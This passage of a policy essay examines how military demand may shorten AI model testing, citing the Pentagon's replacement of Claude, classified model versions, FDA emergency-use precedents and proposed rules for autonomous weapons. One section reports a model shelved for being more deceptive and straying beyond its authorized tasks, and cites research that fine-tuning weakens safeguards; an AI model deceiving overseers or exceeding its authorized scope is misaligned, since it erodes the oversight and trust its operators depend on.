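Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic changed it, or contain hidden biases. The Pentagon could have treated these concerns as matters for testing. A deployed Claude model stays the same until Anthropic trains and delivers a new one, which the Pentagon and the companies that host it evaluate before anyone uses it in operations. The California district court observed that the government's records contained no explanation of why such tests would miss drift or hidden bias.

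Tests often miss rare behaviour, but the Pentagon could have made that objection to any company's models. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so if its tests cannot rule out a hidden fault in Claude, they cannot rule one out in Claude's replacements either.

The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. By 10 September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and Maven had switched months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though Palantir makes Maven and has an interest in saying so. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better than Claude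 and found xAI's Grok much faster. User preference and speed don't measure how often a model misreads intelligence about a target.

The Pentagon may have tested the new models thoroughly in secret. If it hurried, the immediate cause was a deadline it had set in a contract dispute, not a need at the front.

### How military demand could shorten a developer's tests

Military buyers could reward companies for finishing their tests early. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting a new model starts at the model's public release, so a developer that needs six more weeks of tests can finish them before releasing it. By itself, the deadline mainly limits the time for the military's own testing. Developers face pressure from competition. If two companies each plan eight weeks of tests and one finishes in four, it can offer the Pentagon a newer model than its rival's for a month, and the rival may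 cut its tests next time.

The US Navy's new AI strategy measures success mainly by how quickly new data leads to a military response, The Decoder reports. An "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. Approving these changes in peacetime could improve them, because officials would have time to decide which tests to keep, but it could also make exceptions easier to use.

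Orders to hurry do not always work, however. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its leading AI projects. Military contracts are also a small part of the business. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the roughly $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February 2026. That is a weak reason to rush a model that the company also sells to other customers. The designation threatened Anthropic with much larger losses, but it was a penalty for restricting use, not for slow testing.

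### Classified versions that outsiders cannot test

Military demand could also lead to versions of a model that independent researchers never see. Claude already has a separate version for national-security agencies, called Claude Gov. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

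The two versions can also respond differently to the same request. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had some prompts refused because it was using the commercial version. The commercial model's published system card may therefore provide little information about how the government version behaves.

The Decoder reports that the Pentagon plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that extra training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. A military version would therefore need a new evaluation, and only people with security clearances could carry it out or check the results.

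The Pentagon and the hosting companies still tested these secret versions. For each new Claude model, they tried prompts that imitated real tasks and compared the answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic did not supervise this work, which made the testers more independent. But Anthropic also could not see the prompts that troops later typed, so it depended on the Pentagon to report failures that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

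Independent oversight inside the Pentagon may weaken further. The Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would cut funding for the operational test office by two-thirds. If Congress agrees, the office will have less capacity to check models as more companies supply them.

### The delays of late 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late 2026 is evidence against a general rush to release models. The company had planned to release the model in October, but it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI was already supplying models to the Pentagon, so having a military customer did not stop it from acting on a bad result.

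This is a single case, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also concerned a planned general release, and government agencies may still get access to a model that the public cannot use. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, but according to news reports cited by the California district court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

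On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The delay shows that a leading developer will accept some commercial cost for safety. It is weaker evidence about military demand, because the Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic and could not press it for a new model. Delaying training is also different from evaluating a model for longer, although it may give safety researchers more time to prepare a longer evaluation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay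 would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

### Is commercial competition the better explanation?

The clearest reports of rushed evaluation involve commercial launches. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to evaluate new models, down from several months, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

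Both reports came before OpenAI won its first large Pentagon contract, in June 2025, so that contract cannot explain them. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could therefore relax its standards in response to a rival's product launch, even without a war or a military customer.

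Commercial and military pressure can reinforce each other. Governments that fear losing a race with China tell companies to move faster, and companies can cite national security to justify a launch they already wanted for commercial reasons. Military demand can also slow a release, since governments may want to keep a powerful capability to themselves. The Decoder reports that the US government initially blocked the public launch of Anthropic's Fable 5, a less powerful relative of Mythos.

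Researchers would need to know how long each company tested each model to separate the two causes, and whether testing time fell after the company won military work or fell more for government versions of its models. Companies rarely publish these figures. Researchers can make a rough comparison between Anthropic, which was excluded, and rivals that still supply the Pentagon, but the AI security incidents of July 2026 gave several developers new reasons for caution at about the same time.

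## How can an emergency exception be made to end?

The ratchet effect suggests that an emergency exception will often outlast its emergency unless something forces officials to reconsider it. The US government has faced this problem in medicine since 1990. It has several times given people drugs or vaccines before finishing the usual checks, often starting with soldiers, and some of these exceptions ended much better than others.

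### Unapproved drugs in the Gulf War

In late 1990, American troops in Saudi Arabia faced an Iraqi army that had used nerve gas against Iran. The Pentagon wanted to protect them with pyridostigmine bromide tablets and a botulinum vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved either product for this purpose, so the law normally required each recipient's informed consent. The Pentagon argued that a soldier who refused protection could endanger a whole unit.

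On 21 December 1990, the FDA issued an interim rule that took effect immediately. The rule let the FDA's commissioner decide, at the Pentagon's request, that obtaining consent was "not feasible" in a particular military operation. The FDA then granted waivers for both products.

Pyridostigmine bromide was meant to protect against soman, a nerve agent that permanently disables an enzyme the body needs to control its muscles. The drug temporarily ties up some of the enzyme so soman can't reach that portion. It helps only if the soldier also receives antidotes after an attack. Doctors had prescribed it since 1955 for a muscle disease, often at higher doses, so there was plenty of evidence about its safety in patients, but much less about its safety in healthy people who took it in desert heat while using pesticides. Researchers also couldn't ethically expose people to soman to test whether the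 drug worked.

An unnamed serviceman and his wife sued in January 1991 over an FDA rule that allowed the military to waive consent in combat. A district court dismissed their case, Doe v. Sullivan, during the air war. An appeals court upheld the rule in July, after the fighting had ended. Unlike the district court, it held that judges could review such a waiver, but it agreed that the FDA could treat consent as "not feasible" in combat.

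About 250,000 American troops took the tablets. The Pentagon was supposed to give them information sheets, record who took the drug and report side effects, but many troops never received the sheets and the records were poor. This later made it harder to tell whether the drug had contributed to the chronic illness that many veterans developed. The Institute of Medicine found the evidence insufficient, but a federal advisory committee later concluded, in 2008, that the drug had contributed.

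The interim rule stayed in force for almost nine years, although the fighting lasted about six weeks. In 1998, Congress decided that only the president could waive consent, and the FDA repealed the rule in October 1999. No president is known to have used the power for an unapproved drug.

In 2003, the FDA approved pyridostigmine bromide for use against soman, based on animal studies. The decision to give it to troops therefore looks defensible. The Pentagon's failure was to learn very little from exposing a quarter of a million people to a new use of the drug.

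### The anthrax vaccine cases

In December 1997, the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. The government had licensed the vaccine in 1970, relying mainly on a trial of more than 1,200 mill workers. Only 26 of them caught anthrax, 21 through the skin and five by inhaling it. A weapon would spread anthrax through the air, and five cases were too few to show whether the vaccine prevented the inhaled form. Hundreds of service members refused the injections, and the military punished some of them.

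Six unnamed people sued in 2003. That December, Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that the vaccine was not approved for use against inhaled anthrax, and ordered the Pentagon to stop vaccinating troops without their consent unless the president waived their right to refuse. Eight days later, the FDA declared the vaccine effective no matter how anthrax entered the body, and the judge lifted the order for nearly everyone. In October 2004, he blocked the programme again because the FDA had not given the public a proper chance to comment.

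By then, Congress had created another option, the emergency use authorization, in the Project BioShield Act of July 2004. It permits the use of an unapproved medical product, or an unapproved use of an approved one, during a declared emergency. The Pentagon asked for one, and the FDA issued the first such authorization on 27 January 2005. Troops could now refuse the vaccine without punishment, and roughly half of those offered it refused.

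The authorization expired in January 2006. By then, the FDA had collected public comments and again concluded that the vaccine worked against inhaled anthrax. In October 2006, the Pentagon announced that vaccination would again be compulsory for many troops. The soldiers who had sued eventually lost, but only after the FDA had publicly decided the matter on the evidence instead of letting the temporary authorization continue.

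### How an emergency use authorization works

1. The secretary of defense, homeland security or health determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one.
2. The health secretary declares that the situation justifies emergency authorizations.
3. A company or government agency asks the FDA to authorize a particular product for a particular use.
4. The FDA decides whether the evidence meets the legal standard.
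5. If it does, the FDA sets conditions, such as who may receive the product and which side effects doctors must report.
6. The FDA can change or revoke the authorization as evidence accumulates.

Ordinary drug approval requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, usually from controlled trials. For an emergency authorization, the FDA need only find that the product "may be effective" against a serious or life-threatening condition, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. Weighing benefits against risks in this way resembles the earlier inequality, in which an army compares the deaths from delay with the expected deaths from a fault.

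Under the 2004 law, a declaration lasted at most a year unless the health secretary renewed it. Congress removed this limit in 2013, which made even this carefully designed exception easier to leave in place. An authorization now continues until the FDA revokes it or the health secretary ends the declaration, though the FDA must review it periodically. Some COVID-19 authorizations continued after the public health emergency ended in May 2023.

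A fixed expiry date matters because officials rarely have time to review everything. Suppose an office has 40 exceptions, half of which should continue, and can review ten a year. If exceptions last until someone cancels them, 35 will remain after a year. If they lapse unless someone renews them, only five will remain, but 15 of the 30 that nobody reviewed should have been renewed. An office without enough reviewers may also renew everything without reading it.

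### Hydroxychloroquine and the COVID-19 vaccines

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was mainly laboratory results and anecdotal reports. A small French study that drew worldwide attention had left six of its 26 treated patients out of its analysis, including one who died and three who went into intensive care. President Trump had promoted the drug, and critics accused the FDA of giving in to political pressure.

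The British RECOVERY trial randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care with or without hydroxychloroquine. It began enrolling them for this comparison in late March and stopped on 5 June because the drug wasn't helping. On 15 June, 79 days after issuing the authorization, the FDA revoked it, citing the trial, doubts about the dose and reports of heart problems.

The correction was quick, but the authorization had not required anyone to run a randomized trial. Without the British researchers, the FDA might have taken much longer to learn that the drug did not work.

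The FDA asked for much more evidence before authorizing COVID-19 vaccines, because it expected to offer them to healthy people. It told companies in advance that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, and that they should follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. The White House reportedly resisted the two-month requirement. The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. The published trial results were:

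| Product | Outcome | With the product | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Died within 28 days | 421 of 1,561 (27.0%) | 790 of 3,155 (25.0%) |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Developed COVID-19 | 8 of 18,198 (0.04%) | 162 of 18,325 (0.88%) |
| Moderna vaccine | Developed COVID-19 | 11 of 14,134 (0.08%) | 185 of 14,073 (1.31%) |

A vaccine's efficacy is 1 minus the ratio of the two risks, which gives about 95 percent for Pfizer-BioNTech and 94 percent for Moderna. The small difference in deaths in the hydroxychloroquine trial could have been due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a substantial benefit.

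The vaccine companies saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by manufacturing doses before they knew the results, as penicillin makers had done. They still ran the large trial, and waiting for the evidence did some harm. The FDA took three weeks to review Pfizer's application while COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. However, doses were too scarce at first for an earlier decision to have prevented most of those deaths.

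### How do the exceptions for military AI compare?

The closest military equivalents are the waiver of senior review under Directive 3000.09 and the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive non-statutory requirements.

| Feature | Emergency use authorization | Waiver of the senior review | Barrier Removal Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | FDA, after the health secretary's declaration | Deputy Secretary of Defense | A board inside the Pentagon |
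| On what standard? | The product "may be effective", its benefits outweigh its risks and there is no adequate alternative | "Urgent military need", which the directive does not define | No specific safety standard known |
| For how long? | Until the FDA revokes it or the declaration ends | No fixed limit | No fixed limit known |
| With what reporting? | Public notice with reasons, and reports of side effects to the FDA | Notice to congressional committees within 30 days | No public reporting known |
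| Who can revoke it? | FDA | No procedure specified | No outside body known |

The most important difference is that the Pentagon needed another agency to authorize the anthrax vaccine, while the department that wants an autonomous weapon also decides whether its need is urgent enough to waive the review. But an outside decision-maker is not enough. During the Gulf War, the FDA set conditions for the tablets and did too little to enforce them.

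The table makes the weapons waiver look broader than it is. The waiver removes only the senior review, and the weapon must still go through the testing and the legal check. An emergency use authorization lets a product reach patients before it has met the normal standard of evidence.

Besides the 30-day notice, Congress receives a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and, until the end of 2029, annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Earlier defense acts require both, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The reports let lawmakers ask questions, but a congressional committee, unlike the FDA, cannot withdraw a product by itself.

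### Where the comparison breaks down

A targeting system may change every two weeks, so permission to use it would have to specify a software version and which updates need a new decision. A drug's formula, by contrast, is stable, so if a trial shows that a tablet works, the next million tablets should work the same way.

A drug can also stop working when its target changes. In November 2020, the FDA authorized bamlanivimab, an antibody treatment for COVID-19. It revoked the authorization the following April because new variants of the virus were resistant. An army could respond to enemy countermeasures in the same way, by withdrawing a guidance module when its hit rate falls. But an enemy, unlike a virus, could use the test results to adapt, so an army has more reason than the FDA to keep them secret.

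Doctors know who received a drug and can follow up with them. In April 2021, American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. A trial with about 22,000 vaccinated people was too small to reliably reveal a reaction that rare. Officials found it because doctors saw the patients, recognized something unusual and reported it.

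People harmed by a targeting system's error may be behind enemy lines or under rubble, where they cannot report it to the army responsible. If the enemy reports it for them, that army may not believe the report. In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the Israeli army also stopped checking the results of many strikes. A reporting rule for weapons would therefore need someone to investigate a random sample of strikes, including ones the crews considered successful.

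The largest difference between drugs and weapons is consent. A patient usually accepts a drug's risks in the hope of benefiting from it, and can refuse, while a family living next to a suspected militant has no such choice and gets none of the benefit. The FDA's standard that benefits must outweigh risks would therefore be too weak for weapons if an army counted only the benefit to its own troops.

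Antibody tests for COVID-19 may be a closer comparison than drugs. Like a target recognizer, such a test sorts cases into two groups and can produce false positives and false negatives. In March 2020, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests based on their own checks. Many turned out to be unreliable. In May, the FDA gave companies ten business days to apply for authorization and required at least 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The National Cancer Institute tested products independently, and within weeks the FDA had removed more than two dozen tests from its public list.

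That correction didn't require a long trial, because the government checked each test against a panel of blood samples whose status it already knew. A defence ministry could similarly keep a secret set of labelled images and require every new version of a target recognizer to reach a published minimum score on it. This would catch poor software quickly, though it wouldn't show how well the software works against a new form of camouflage.

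### The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change those provisions with a memo. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included largely similar language in its annual defense bill in June.

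Under the Coons-Reed bill, an approval would last three years, a limit similar to the expiry date that Congress removed from emergency authorizations of medicines. Weapons that the Pentagon had approved or exempted under the old rules would also need a new review. But the bill would treat a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved. A developer that updates its software every two weeks would release about 78 versions in three years, so the meaning of "substantially similar" could matter more than the expiry date.

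The bill would make the operational test office responsible for realistic testing regardless of how the Pentagon buys a system, which would close the gap that the middle tier of acquisition can leave. It would also put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of verifying each system before development and before fielding, whereas the directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, is also one of the main advocates of faster adoption, so the reviewer would be less independent than the FDA.

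Some exceptions for war would remain. The under secretary could "temporarily" waive an updated legal review for more than a year, with no maximum, if the Pentagon was deploying the system in response to a conflict. The defense secretary could also exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives under human supervision. Congress would receive notice, and any of its defense committees could block the exemption within 30 days. This is a stronger outside check than the one on the present waiver, but courts might reject it because the Supreme Court struck down another kind of congressional veto in 1983.

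The committee's version would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would require systems to record how they selected targets. This is the nearest equivalent to the FDA's reports of side effects. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents, but crews will report them only if they do not expect punishment.

The committee also drew on U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). The bill would have the operational test office publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together. Outsiders could then judge whether the requirements were reasonable even if the test results stayed secret.

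The main objection to the Senate provisions is that they may demand more than the Pentagon can do. They give the operational test office a large new job while the administration proposes to cut its budget by two-thirds. If Congress passes the rules without the money, weapons will either wait for review or get a superficial one. Another objection is that the provisions are vague. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's text bars lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The text lists features that systems must have, such as a way for operators to stop them, but officials would still have to decide how much judgment is appropriate.

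None of this was law by the autumn. The House passed its own defense bill on 22 July, 216 to 212, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). The Senate bill failed to reach the floor in a 50–46 vote. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Democrats blocked it over the Trump administration's handling of the Iran war. The dispute therefore also delayed rules for the weapons used in that war. In mid-September, the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text. The House version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more discretion.

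### A minimum time for human decisions

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defences against fast attacks. ARI argues that without at least a few seconds to think, an operator can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice.

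A five-second minimum for reviewing each target is easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" judgment, because investigators can check the time in the weapon's records. But one Israeli officer spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and still checked almost nothing. At five seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes without breaking the law.

The requirement is also hardest to meet where autonomy is most useful. ARI acknowledges that the case for autonomous weapons is strongest where jamming cuts the link to the operator. A drone without that link cannot wait for a human decision. Commanders would therefore need the waiver most often in the kind of war Ukraine is fighting, and it could become routine there.

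The five-second rule is still a proposal. A separate House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" for both autonomous and AI-enabled weapons. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in July, and it went to committee.

A rule on review time would probably work better if it also specified what the reviewer must see. Another five seconds with the same database entry would not have changed the outcome at the school in Minab, but seeing a recent satellite image beside the old one might have.

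### Conditions in contracts

A government can also make testing a condition of buying a system. It has the most influence before it signs a contract, because afterwards military units start to depend on the product. ARI proposes that companies show their systems meet standards for robustness, human oversight and other qualities before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a standard document that lists its tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses.

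Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, required documents and test methods. A small company could then design a drone to meet the requirements from the beginning instead of discovering them during negotiations. They also recommend that the contract settle who is responsible if the system fails. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how far governments already follow such principles when they speed up their purchasing.

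A contract could also set an expiry date for the exception. For example, a ministry at war might buy 500 guidance modules after a one-month trial, on condition that the manufacturer finishes the night and winter tests within six months. If the manufacturer missed the deadline, the ministry would stop paying for new modules and the army would use the old ones only in conditions where they had been tested. The manufacturer would then lose money by postponing the tests, rather than saving money as it does under an open-ended exception.

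The main objection is that a certificate which takes a year to obtain could keep a useful drone from the front and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Another weakness is that only the buyer can enforce a contract. Officials who want to meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models have little reason to insist on a slow test.

### Who would do the testing?

All these proposals depend on testers who can check a company's claims. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, supports faster adoption of military AI but argues that the Pentagon should modernize testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. He recommends investing in test environments and in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Like Schmidt and Guertin, he warns that cutting testing capacity could discourage adoption.

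Steckler also expects a major war to remove many of the obstacles to military AI, including lengthy reviews. That is a good reason to build test capacity in peacetime. An army that already has jamming ranges, recorded battlefield scenes and trained testers can run a useful trial in a month. Without these, it may have to choose between a long delay and no test.

The House Armed Services Committee proposed regional testing hubs and a central repository of facilities that could test weapons, including ones owned by universities and companies. This could shorten the wait for a test range, but it would not make testing more independent, because a military service could still leave out the conditions in which its weapon fails.

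In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered a Pentagon team to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the framework could arrive too late for the models in use now. The requirement to assess major systems also covers only those with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a program that ten officers use to choose targets.

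Basumallik and colleagues see a reason to leave the details to the Pentagon, because performance standards written into law could quickly become outdated. The FDA's experience with antibody tests suggests a compromise in which the law requires an independent test with a minimum score, and the testing office sets that score and can raise it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

National rules do not remove the fear that a rival will deploy first. A treaty could reduce that fear if all the main military powers joined. The latest talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. When the talks ended on 21 November 2026, participating countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

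Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting formal negotiations, but *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked them. Activists also accused the United States of resisting stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty.

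The main obstacle is that the convention requires consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. The countries building the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from limits on them, so a text they all accept is likely to be weak.

Even a strong treaty might not cover much of the problem. A ban on weapons that act without human control might not apply to Lavender or Maven, which propose targets for people to approve. It also would not require anyone to test permitted weapons properly. Inspectors would have trouble checking compliance, because one software update could remove a drone's autonomy before they arrive and another could restore it after they leave.

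Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the consensus forum, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That treaty now has more than 150 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could take effect sooner than one reached by consensus, but it probably would not bind the countries whose weapons most worry its members.
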